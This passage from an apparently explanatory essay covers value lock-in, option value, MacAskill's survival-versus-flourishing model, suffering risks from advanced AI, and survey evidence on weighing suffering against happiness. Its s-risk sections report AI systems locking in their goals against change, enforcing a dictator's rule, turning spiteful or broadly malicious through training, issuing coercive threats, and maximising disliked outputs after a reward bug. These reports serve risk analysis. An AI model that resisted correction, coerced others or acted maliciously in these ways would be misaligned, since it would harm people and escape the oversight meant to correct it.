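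Rulers would also no longer have to die. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But old age may be a smaller obstacle than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so loyal enforcers probably matter more than long life.

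Coups and revolutions succeed when soldiers and officials join in or stand aside, and AI enforcers with stable goals would do neither. They could also watch everyone. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so one AI observer for each of eight billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. At the slowest of those rates, the observers would cost about $20 trillion a year after two decades, and at the fastest, about $2 trillion a year after one. Finnveden and colleagues also expect AGI to make the world much richer, and they doubt that a regime would need so much surveillance.

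A society might make itself permanent if it could choose what its citizens want. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has designed, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. People could also fix their own beliefs. A religious zealot, for example, might choose to become so certain that no evidence could change their mind.

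The last group of mechanisms would remove outside shocks. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and a civilisation that had already made every important invention would face no disruption from new ones. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight, and machines running on nuclear power could survive without sunlight. Even without a world government, the balance of power might stop changing if defence became much easier than attack, as it might between star systems. Finnveden and colleagues regard alien civilisations as the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable regime.

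A regime does not need all of this at the start. MacAskill suggests that a government sure of ten years in power could use them to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of falling in each of these ever longer periods. It then has about a 6% chance of surviving the 27 periods needed to last a billion years. If the chance of falling also halves each period, the government has an 81% chance of never falling. But if the chance is instead 10% every decade, the government has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting even a thousand years. For a very long lock-in, then, the chance of falling in any given decade has to keep shrinking as the regime ages.

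### Reasons to doubt that anything lasts so long

No human institution has lasted close to a million years. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve, and the Aztec empire about a century. MacAskill replies that past instability had causes that technology could remove, such as death and invasion. That is a fair reply, but a society run by AI may have new causes of instability. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure about cybersecurity, because centralised power may be vulnerable to a single attack that a more divided world would survive.

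Their claims are also mostly about what is feasible. They are confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, but they say they cannot rule out every source of drift in an AI's values. A regime that stops developing technology too early, however, cannot leave Earth before the ageing Sun makes the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years, and it can never control the resources of other stars. The easiest lock-in to achieve is therefore far smaller in scale than the futures in Bostrom's estimates.

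It is also unclear whether people would choose permanence. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody may want an institution they couldn't change, and that after long enough reflection most people might come to similar conclusions about what is good, in which case it would matter less who started out in charge. But MacAskill points to the many purges by which rulers have tried to entrench an ideology. And if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one eventually.

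Supporters disagree about how solid the case is. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in as one of the weak points in the blog's argument that this century could be uniquely important, and calls the blog's main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill guesses, without data, that the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. Even a much smaller figure would matter to the expected value calculation, since a 1% chance that some improvement lasts ten million centuries gives it an expected duration of at least 100,000 centuries.

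### What waiting is worth

It can be better to delay a choice that may be permanent. Suppose that a world government could adopt an unchangeable constitution today. The constitution has a 60% chance of being sound, which would make the future worth 100, and a 40% chance of having a terrible flaw, which would make the future worth −50. Without the constitution, the future is worth 30. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, which is more than 30, so on today's beliefs the government should go ahead.

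Now suppose the government can choose again in a second period, after research has shown whether the constitution is sound. If it waits, it can adopt a sound constitution and do without an unsound one, so the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72. Economists call the extra 32 points option value. The first calculation left them out because it assumed that a government that didn't adopt the constitution now never could. Expected value gives the right answer once the calculation includes the later choice.

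Waiting has option value only if the research is accurate enough to change the government's decision. If the research gives the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 57.2, and the option value falls to 17.2. If it is right only 55% of the time, the option value is zero, because the constitution would have an expected value of about 33 even after an unfavourable result, and the government would still adopt it.

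Whoever has the option to change course must also be willing to use it. A global dictator could in principle reflect, admit a mistake and give up power, so in a narrow sense many futures would remain open. But MacAskill points out that nobody could press a dictator to answer objections, and that people who seize power are more likely than most to be cruel.

Delay alone may lose little, since on Bostrom's figures a ten-million-year delay loses no more expected value than a one-percentage-point risk of extinction. The larger worry is what others do in the meantime. If there is a 30% chance that a rival uses the delay to impose a permanent tyranny worth −100, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 72 − 0.3 × 100 = 20.4, and the government does better to adopt its imperfect constitution now. The two options are equally good when the chance of tyranny is about 19%.

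Doing nothing about space settlement could be irreversible. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies. If settlers can easily defend what they reach, a world that puts off deciding how to share the stars in effect gives them permanently to whoever arrives first. Keeping the decision open would require an authority strong enough to stop everyone from launching, and that authority might itself become permanent.

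### Surviving and flourishing

The basic case for better futures can also be used to compare the loss from a mediocre lock-in with the loss from extinction. In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) writes the expected value of the future as roughly S × F. S, for Surviving, is the probability that nothing this century makes a future of near-zero value almost certain. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1.

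The two shortfalls are 1 − S and 1 − F. Removing a fraction k of the first adds k(1 − S)F to the expected value, and removing the same fraction of the second adds kS(1 − F). Dividing the second gain by the first gives

S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

The fraction k cancels, so the ratio is the same for a 1% improvement as for a complete cure. The ratio equals the odds of surviving, S/(1 − S), multiplied by the odds (1 − F)/F. The first row of the table uses the inputs from the earlier example, in which the two gains were 72 points and 2 points. The last column shows the gain from one more percentage point of F divided by the gain from one more percentage point of S.

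| S | F | Odds multiplied | Ratio for equal fractions of each shortfall | Ratio for equal percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 4 × 9 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 × 19 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 × 99 | 9,801 | 99 |

MacAskill prefers the larger ratios because they fit a standard way of comparing causes, which is to ask how much good it would do to solve a given proportion of each problem. But solving 1% of one problem can be a much bigger task than solving 1% of another. In the bottom row, removing 1% of the shortfall in survival raises S from 0.99 to 0.9901. Removing 1% of the shortfall in flourishing raises F from 0.01 to 0.0199, which nearly doubles the value of the whole future. The ratio of 9,801 shows how much room for improvement there is, not the relative value of a dollar or a year's work. With less extreme inputs, 0.65 for S and 0.5 for F, the ratio is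 only 1.9. MacAskill's own estimate is about 100.

He has a further argument for putting less weight on survival. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. F then averages 10%. But if we prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, because most catastrophes occur there. The expected F of the futures we save is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, about a fifth of the average. MacAskill concedes that the correlation could run the other way. For example, if computers could get far more out of each calculation than they do now, AI would be more dangerous, but the best futures would also hold more value.

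### Why a pleasant future could lose almost everything

All this depends on F being low, and a low F is surprising if we picture a rich and peaceful world. *No easy eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), describes such a world, which it calls common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people live in freedom and great happiness, wars have ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. The essay then discusses how such a world could still fall far short of the best.

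A future could fall short by being too small, or by giving digital minds much worse lives than they might have had. Its people might choose pleasure when knowledge and friendship matter more, or the reverse. If the value of a future is the product of several such factors, doing badly on one can ruin it. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any score between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. That is less than 7% of the value of a future better than 99.9% of the others, which is worth 0.48.

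Independence is a strong assumption, since a society wise enough to get one question right will probably do better on the rest. If all five scores were always equal, the average would rise to one sixth, which is still far below the maximum.

Forethought's more general argument is based on how value might grow with resources. On the total view, value grows roughly in proportion to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Using the resources well matters just as much, because the best uses may be far more valuable than ordinary good ones. On such a view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

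Many people will take that as a reason to think that value has a ceiling. But if the ceiling is on the value of the whole universe, value would in practice still grow in proportion to our resources. The universe is so large that humanity could only change its total value slightly, and a short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight.

The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star would achieve at least half of the maximum value. If we count good and bad things separately, under limits of the same size, then one star's worth of misery would subtract at least half of the maximum. A civilisation across 10²² stars could therefore be less than half as good as the best possible one if it put one part in 10²² of its resources to bad uses.

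A less demanding view subtracts the bad from the good first and applies the ceiling to the result. Forethought objects that this makes tiny changes decisive. If a future contained a million galaxies of misery and just enough happy galaxies to balance them, it would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it count as mostly great. That is strange, but no stranger than preferring a 0.001% chance of a near-best future to a guaranteed utopia. Forethought makes a good case that most views of value count only a narrow range of futures as mostly great, but its case for rejecting the other views is weaker.

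How bad a pleasant lock-in would be depends on whether one's view of value is bounded or unbounded. In one of Forethought's illustrations, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on a bounded one. Being stuck there forever would lose 99.99% as much value as extinction on the unbounded view and 20% as much on the bounded one. A 10% chance of that lock-in would therefore be about as bad as a 10% chance of extinction on the unbounded view, and a 2% chance on the bounded one.

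### Where the comparison is weakest

MacAskill says that if the case for working on flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability, meaning how much progress a given effort would bring. Most people already want to avoid dying, and a company or a single country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for AI safety research. Fair rules for space or for digital minds, by contrast, would need wide agreement, sometimes from parties whose interests the rules would hurt, and some of these questions may come up only after AI has transformed the world.

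He guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. With his scale ratio of 100, work on flourishing could be 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival. With a ratio of 1.9, it could be as little as 0.19 times as valuable. His best evidence for optimism is that work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago and is now a field with dozens of organisations. But that field had years to develop, and he accepts that new work on flourishing may not produce results before superintelligence arrives. The results must also last, because if an improvement in F has only a 1% chance of surviving the upheavals ahead, the 36 in the table drops to 0.36.

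Another difficulty is that the ratio depends on how the best feasible future is defined. MacAskill places it at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. In the five-factor model with independent scores and S at 0.8, the ratio is about 78 at that percentile, 57 at the 99.9th and 32 at the 99th. Changing the percentile doesn't make any action more or less useful. Someone choosing between two projects needs to know how much value each would add, and they can't get that from the distance to an ideal.

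The most serious gap is in how the model handles futures worse than nothing. Only futures worth almost exactly zero count as failures to survive, so MacAskill puts s-risks under F, where an average can hide them. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 99% chance of a future worth 0.15 and a 1% chance of one worth −5. F is then 0.0985, almost the same as the 0.1 in the first row of the table. With S at 0.8, replacing the terrible future with an empty one would add 0.04 to the expected value, about twice as much as removing all risk of extinction.

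MacAskill also assumes that F is positive. If it were negative, raising the chance of survival would make the expected value worse, and the ratio would be meaningless. He recognises that F could be negative for the worlds we save even if it is positive on average, because a world at high risk of extinction may also be at high risk of extreme suffering. If F in his two-world example is −2% in the badly run world and 22% in the well-run one, the average is still 10%, but the futures saved by preventing a catastrophe now have an expected value of −0.8%.

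## How advanced AI could produce extreme suffering

The terrible futures that were given a probability of 0.1% or 1% in the examples so far could come about in several ways. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possible causes into incidental, agential and natural ones. Incidental suffering is a by-product of something somebody wants. Agential suffering is deliberate. Natural suffering involves no powerful agent, as with the suffering of wild animals. Baumann calls his examples informed guesses and thinks that causes nobody has imagined yet might matter more than all his examples together. Similarly, a medieval scholar listing the dangers of future wars would have missed the atomic bomb.

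### Suffering as a by-product

Factory farming is the usual precedent. Farmers don't want their animals to suffer, but keeping them in miserable conditions is the cheapest way to produce meat. According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year around 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. Baumann doesn't count even this as an s-risk, because the suffering would have to be several orders of magnitude greater.

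Digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, could make that scale possible. A civilisation spread across many galaxies would need an enormous amount of computing, and some of its programs might be able to suffer. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, call these programs suffering subroutines. They also worry that a superintelligence might simulate people to study human psychology, or simulate the evolution of life to estimate how common other civilisations are. If the simulations were detailed enough for the beings in them to be conscious, those beings would feel real hunger and fear, and sentient characters in a war game would feel real pain.

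For any of this to happen, digital minds must be able to suffer, and somebody must have a reason to create huge numbers of them. The suffering must also be useful, or at least expensive to remove, and whoever is in charge must not care enough to pay to remove it.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Their median estimate was a 90% probability that digital minds can exist in principle, but they disagreed about whether the welfare of such minds would be positive or negative overall. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample may overrepresent people who think digital minds are especially likely or important.

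It is much less clear that suffering would be useful. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, so it may be the simplest way to make an agent avoid damage. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as flight or attack, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. A superintelligence that wanted obedient workers might therefore find fear much more useful than joy. But engineers could use designs that evolution never found. The economist Robin Hanson expects that copies of human brains running on computers would spend most of their time working and still be generally happy. DiGiovanni thinks suffering of this kind is unlikely by default if painless minds turn out to be very easy to design.

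Suffering caused as a by-product lasts only as long as the method that causes it is the cheapest and the people or machines in charge are indifferent to it. Machines reduced the demand for forced labour, and meat grown from cells might reduce the demand for factory farming. The suffering could become permanent if no painless method ever became cheaper and indifference to it were locked in, for example by an AI that protects its own goals from change.

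Aligning AI with its makers' wishes would help prevent suffering caused by a system that pursues only its own goal, but not if the makers were also indifferent to suffering. An AI that faithfully served people who care only about humans could treat digital workers much as we treat chickens. Even an AI with a benevolent goal might cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that aims to maximize happiness and takes literally Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost with every second of delay in settling space. It might build its first settlement robots with minds that suffer, because designing better ones would take longer.

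### Suffering inflicted on purpose

Few people enjoy hurting others, but those who do may be unusually likely to gain power. DiGiovanni cites research finding that sadism correlates with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, traits that suggest skill at manipulation and a desire for control. Revenge is a much more common motive for causing suffering. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and this belief has lasted through most of history, so it may well survive into the far future. Technology that kept prisoners alive indefinitely would remove the limit that death now places on punishment.

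A cruel person or group would need vast resources and freedom from interference to inflict cruelty on an astronomical scale. Their rule would also have to be stable for the cruelty to last, and AI enforcers could make it stable. An AI that does what its makers want will also do what cruel makers want, so alignment doesn't protect against this. DiGiovanni lists this among the ways progress on alignment could backfire.

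Dividing power equally would not be enough to prevent extreme suffering either. Sotala and Gloor consider a superintelligence whose creators tell it to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. With about 20 billion galaxies within reach, each of eight billion people could have two. If one owner in a million used their galaxies for cruelty, that would be 8,000 people with 16,000 galaxies.

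AI systems might also become cruel without anyone intending it. In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, training rewards a system that wants its opponent to lose as much as it rewards one that wants to win. The *Center on Long-Term Risk Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes unpublished experiments on whether training in such games makes AI systems spiteful in other settings. It also describes published work on emergent misalignment, in which language models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, can become malicious much more generally. This is weak evidence for s-risks, because a chatbot that produces malicious text need not have any lasting goal of making others suffer. Researchers at the Center also helped develop a simple countermeasure called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly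 ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

### Threats between powerful agents

An agent that does not value suffering at all could still cause it by making threats. Suppose an AI would gain 100 units of value if a rival gave in to a threat and lose 50 by carrying it out, and it expects the rival to give in 90% of the time. The AI must carry out at least some of the threats that fail, or nobody will believe the next one. If it always does, making the threat has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, but one time in ten both sides end up with an outcome that neither wanted.

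Conflict involving advanced AI could produce extreme suffering only if at least two agents were powerful enough to harm each other and failed to reach a bargain that both would prefer. Human wars show that such failures happen. The standard explanations are that each side hides its true strength and that neither can trust the other to keep a promise. AI systems might find ways around both problems, for instance by letting a rival inspect their code, but nobody knows whether they would.

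The target must also care about the threat. Creating miserable minds puts no pressure on an AI that is indifferent to suffering, but it might work very well on a compassionate one. Sotala and Gloor therefore warn against making reducing suffering an AI's fallback goal when there are several superintelligences, because the others would then have a reason to create suffering to coerce it. Aligning one AI with humane values would not remove the danger, and could make that AI a better target.

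An AI could try to make a threat more frightening by committing in advance to a punishment lasting a million years. If the threat failed, the AI would be unable to call off the punishment, which might continue even after one side had won any war between them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AI companies to make it more likely that their systems use safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as under the old way, whatever happens. For example, two AIs about to go to war could agree to simulate the war, without any conscious soldiers, and divide resources as the simulated winner would have done. The Center is also studying when AI systems would fail to adopt such methods on their own, and when promoting the methods might undermine them.

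### The suffering of animals, left alone or spread

Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators without anyone causing it. If other planets have animals like ours, suffering may already exist on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni notes that the Milky Way could have billions of planets capable of supporting life. Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than other kinds, because we have seen no sign of life elsewhere and have little reason to expect a huge new source of natural suffering.

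We could create biospheres on other planets by making the planets habitable or by sending microbes to them. Baumann would call the resulting suffering incidental, since it would be a side effect of human plans. The incentive to create these biospheres seems fairly weak, because digital minds would need far fewer resources than animals and could do more work. But some people value wild nature for its own sake and would not accept digital minds as a substitute.

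Natural suffering can last without lock-in, because once life is established on a planet, evolution can continue for billions of years unless somebody intervenes. A future civilisation might not intervene because it didn't care, had other priorities, or feared making things worse. Better forecasting, with help from AI, would weaken only the last reason. Whether alignment would help depends on what the AI's makers want, and many people today want to leave nature undisturbed. Trying to rescue distant animals could also do harm. DiGiovanni points out that a civilisation able to reach them would control the resources needed for the other kinds of s-risk.

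### When alignment almost succeeds

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a completely wrong goal is unlikely to try to increase suffering. A goal that concerns conscious minds but specifies the wrong things for them may be worse. DiGiovanni gives a small example from OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly. Because of a bug, the model instead used what it had learned about people's dislikes to produce as many of those outputs as it could.

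A flaw in an AI's values could have a similar effect. In Victorian London, some opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth worried more about the improper dreams it might cause than about the pain. Sotala and Gloor use this case to show how an AI that learned its values from human history might put a concern like this above preventing suffering.

One proposed safeguard is never to give an AI a complete description of what humans value. The AI then could not work out which futures we would find worst, so a reversed goal would not lead it to them. Another is a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails a safety check. Both proposals aim to avoid terrible futures without guaranteeing good ones, which may be easier than full alignment.

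DiGiovanni concludes that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. Alignment makes indifferent AI systems less likely but near misses more likely, and it gives cruel people better tools. Even if alignment failed, we might still keep traits such as spite or a readiness to make threats out of AI systems. Sotala and Gloor are more hopeful about alignment, because most people would not want suffering on this scale and an aligned superintelligence could prevent it everywhere. They are probably right that a careful and humane group in control of such an AI would greatly lower the risk, but alignment by itself doesn't make the people in control careful or humane.

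### How likely s-risks are compared with extinction

Sotala and Gloor call the probability of s-risks comparable to that of extinction. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, and Baumann leaves the question open. None of them gives a number or a method for calculating one.

The two rankings may not conflict. Sotala and Gloor, like Baumann, compare an s-risk only with Earth's past suffering, so a mostly happy future can still contain one. They distinguish such a future from a net suffering outcome, in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. A pan-generational net suffering outcome, in which they do so over the whole of history, is worse still.

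A future in which a small minority is miserable might be about as likely as extinction, while a future in which most lives are miserable might be far less likely. If one unit of happiness balances one unit of suffering, only the mostly miserable future is worse than extinction. So it would be a mistake to combine the severity of that future with the probability of the one in which only a minority is miserable.

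Few people outside a small circle have examined these judgements. Sotala and Gloor worked at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, and DiGiovanni joined its research staff later. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, counts fewer than 50 people in the world working on s-risks. It rates the problem below its top priorities because it knows of fewer good opportunities to help.

### Why the worst outcomes may be very improbable

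Sceptics point out that almost everybody wants happiness and hardly anybody wants misery for its own sake. Ben West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor discuss, describes people as "not evil, just lazy". He thinks they tolerate cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want and will drop it when they find an easier way. He accepts that massive suffering is still possible, because the easiest method could be cruel.

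Carl Shulman argues that even a slight preference for kindness could make happiness outweigh suffering. Suppose a civilisation can turn energy into intense happiness or intense suffering with equal efficiency. If it spends 1% of its resources on happiness and 0.1% on suffering, it produces ten times as much happiness as suffering. The suffering would still be astronomical, and someone who gives suffering more than ten times the weight of happiness would consider this future worse than an empty one.

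There is also no direct evidence of s-risks. Factory farming and slavery show that societies can tolerate enormous suffering to get cheap goods, but we can't infer from them whether digital workers would suffer, or whether a richer society would tolerate that suffering.

Defenders of s-risk work reply that a rare outcome can still account for most of the expected suffering. If 99.9% of possible futures contained one unit of suffering each, and the remaining 0.1% contained 100,000 units each, the expected amount would be about 101 units, and 99% of it would come from the rare futures. Shifting a tenth of the rare futures' probability to the ordinary ones would prevent about 10 units of expected suffering. Removing all suffering from the ordinary futures would prevent only about one.

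The arithmetic is correct, but the terrible futures outweigh ordinary suffering only if their probability is not too small relative to their severity. If their probability were one in 100 million, they would add 0.001 units to the expected total, and ordinary suffering would matter far more. We can't infer which of these probabilities is closer to the truth from the fact that nobody wants such outcomes.

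Several unlikely causes can also add up to a larger risk. Ten independent causes with a 1% chance each give about a 10% chance that at least one occurs. But the causes described above are not independent, because most of them require digital minds that can suffer. If the chance that such minds would exist in large numbers were one in a thousand, the chance that any of the causes requiring them would occur could be no higher, however many there were. The survey results make such a low figure hard to defend, though they are much weaker evidence about whether the suffering would be useful to anyone.

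### The Center's doubts about its own work

Even if a risk is substantial, we can act on it only if we can tell which actions reduce it. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), Jesse Clifton wrote that for about six years he had considered reducing s-risks the most important work in the world. He was stepping down as the Center's executive director because he had come to believe that we are clueless about whether attempts to reduce s-risks lower or raise expected total suffering. The Center's other conceptual researchers, including DiGiovanni, had reached a similar view, but its remaining staff and its board had not.

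Clifton shifted part of his time to funding animal welfare work, which he thought his values were more likely to support, although he thought cluelessness might undermine that work too. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously but still believed the Center should continue. They conceded that its work is hard to make robust, particularly because the outcomes it tries to prevent have a "low absolute likelihood".

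The low likelihood matters because side effects can easily be as large as the intended effect. Suppose a project prevents a terrible outcome in three of every million possible futures and causes an equally bad outcome in two of every million. The project is worthwhile, but if the two numbers were swapped it would do more harm than good, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities accurately enough to tell which is larger. Some possible side effects are already known, such as alignment work making near misses more likely or a compassionate AI attracting threats.

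In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) announced a move to Forethought, mainly because of ethical differences with the Center, whose values put more weight on preventing suffering. Taylor also warned that many intuitive approaches to s-risks backfire. By the end of 2025, the Center was developing tools to judge when a project would reduce s-risks and when it might increase them. It planned to apply the tools to its own work on malicious AI behaviour and on bargaining.

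## How suffering is weighed against lost happiness

Taylor and the Center on Long-Term Risk differed over the exchange rate, meaning how much weight suffering should get relative to happiness. Some philosophers give the two equal weight, a rate of one, and some give suffering a larger but finite weight. On a lexical view, the rate is infinite for the worst suffering, so no amount of happiness can outweigh it. A few go further and hold that happiness has no value of its own, so only suffering counts.

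### What counts as one unit

Most people would refuse a day of torture even if a day of their greatest happiness came with it. They may be giving suffering extra weight, or they may think that torture is more intense than any pleasure they have known. Someone who refuses only for the second reason could still give equal weight to suffering and happiness of equal intensity.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Shulman imagines computers designed to produce as much feeling as possible per unit of energy. Such hardware is called hedonium if it is built for pleasure and dolorium if it is built for pain. Shulman argues that the two would be equally efficient. Evolution may have made human pain more intense than human pleasure, because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in seconds but can seldom gain as much so fast. Designers of artificial minds could ignore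 that history and might produce pleasures far stronger than any we know.

One way to define the exchange rate between suffering and happiness is by the trades a person would accept. Shulman uses trades between hedonium and dolorium to distinguish traditional utilitarians from negative-leaning ones. Someone who would accept a joule of dolorium in return for a joule of hedonium has a rate of 1, and someone who insists on ten joules of hedonium has a rate of 10.

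Knutsson points out that Shulman's comparison leaves out the cost of making the hardware and its software. Hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to build than hardware for pleasure, even if both ran equally well. Also, no instrument measures how much feeling a joule produces, so if a joule of dolorium strikes us as ten times as bad as a joule of hedonium is good, we can't tell whether the pain is ten times as intense or whether we give equal pain ten times the weight.

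### Equal weights

Classical utilitarians want to maximise total pleasure minus total pain, and they give equal weight to pleasures and pains of equal intensity. Their best argument is that people can often judge such trades for themselves. If someone spends an hour in mild pleasure and an hour in mild pain, and finds the two hours together exactly neutral, counting the pain double implies that the hours were bad on balance, although the only person affected disagrees. The psychiatrist Brent Kious, in *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, also denies that suffering has special moral significance, at least if suffering means distress at a threat to something one cares about.

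However, giving suffering and happiness equal weight can mean preferring a world of extreme suffering to one with none. Magnus Vinding compares two such worlds in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. In one, everyone lives for a century without pleasure or pain. In the other, one person endures a century of torture, and everyone else gets fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and then a single tiny pleasure. With equal weights, the fifty years of torture and the fifty years of pleasure cancel out. If a century of torture is as bad as a trillion tiny pleasures are good, and there are more than a trillion other people, classical utilitarians have to prefer the second world, even though everyone in it is tortured for at least fifty years.

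A defender can say that we can't picture the fifty good years because none of us has felt pleasure as intense as the pain of torture. *Against negative utilitarianism* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a similar answer to another of Vinding's cases, that if we doubt tiny pleasures can outweigh pinpricks, we may be imagining pleasures that are too weak. Vinding objects that this assumes what it should prove. He is right that stipulating that a pleasure and a pain are equally intense doesn't show that they cancel morally. But the intuition against the trade isn't very reliable either, because the people who have it know far more about intense pain than about intense pleasure.

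### Extra weight and the survey evidence

Ordinary people seem to want somewhat more than one unit of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked American participants to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom felt as if they were falling in love while the rest felt something like torture. Participants stated what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. Others, who considered a world in which everyone had the same mixture of happy and unhappy time, gave almost the same answers.

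Two later experiments varied the intensity of the happiness and suffering. One used a scale on which −100 is the worst suffering imaginable and −1 is very mild unhappiness, with happiness mirrored on the positive side. In the other, the feelings were mild, and participants were told that the happiness and the suffering were exactly equal in intensity.

| What participants weighed | Average share of happy people required | Happy people per unhappy person |
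|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness against extreme suffering, no scale | 76% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness against extreme suffering, with scale | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness against extreme suffering, with scale | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness against mild suffering, with scale | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness against mild suffering, with scale | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild feelings of exactly equal intensity | 62% | 1.6 |

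The last row is the best evidence that people give suffering extra weight, because participants had accepted that the feelings were equally strong. But the most common answer in that experiment was 51%, and 37% of participants asked for 51% or less.

The rows with mixed intensities show why the ratios shouldn't be read as exchange rates. If mild counts as 1 unit and extreme as 100, then 4.5 mildly happy people per extremely unhappy person means 4.5 units of happiness against 100 of suffering, a rate of 0.045. The 1.6 extremely happy people per mildly unhappy person imply a rate of about 160. No single rate could produce both averages. Participants evidently responded much more to the number of people than to how they felt.

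Averages of percentages also hide extreme opinions. If half the participants answer 51% and half answer 99%, the average is 75%, or three happy people for each unhappy one. Yet half of the participants want 99 happy people for each unhappy one. Someone with a lexical view would presumably answer 100%, which would raise the average only slightly.

Other ways of asking give very different results. In one study, 157 participants judged how good or bad it would be to add one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person to a world of a million people at a neutral level of happiness. They found adding the happy person about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the study for The Unjournal, has only weak confidence in that result because such judgements may depend on which other options people have in mind.

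People demand much more happiness when they have to act. In a pilot study that Vinding describes in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, 172 people wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button that created a new world. In an older pilot that Caviola and colleagues mention, 14 people could press a button to give one stranger a minute of intense pain and another stranger intense pleasure. The least demanding participant wanted 800 minutes of pleasure before pressing it. These answers probably reflect partly a reluctance to cause harm rather than a judgement about which world is better. But that reluctance can't explain an informal survey of 99 people about their own lives, in which around 45% said no number of extra happy years would make them accept one minute of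 extreme suffering.

Population size matters too. Participants in one of the Caviola experiments preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. For unhappy people, their preference for the smaller population grew stronger as the numbers rose. Vinding infers that most people would put preventing huge miserable populations ahead of creating huge happy ones. If so, their exchange rate is not fixed. Suppose happy lives can add at most 100 units of value in total, while each miserable life subtracts one. A future with 101 miserable lives is then bad no matter how many happy people it contains.

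This view is possible, and some philosophers have been drawn to it, but the survey is weak evidence for it. None of the populations was close to astronomical in size. Participants were told that overpopulation would not be a problem, yet their preference for one billion happy people over ten billion suggests that many still worried about it.

A finite weight on suffering also permits the kind of trade that makes equal weights hard to accept. On the total view with equal weights, a world full of wonderful lives with no suffering is worse than a world in which an even larger number of people live in torment, as long as enough others have lives barely worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Raising the weight on suffering from 1 to 10 only means that the second world needs ten times as many barely good lives to be better. DiGiovanni has argued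 that anyone who finds the conclusion intolerable has a reason to go beyond finite weights.

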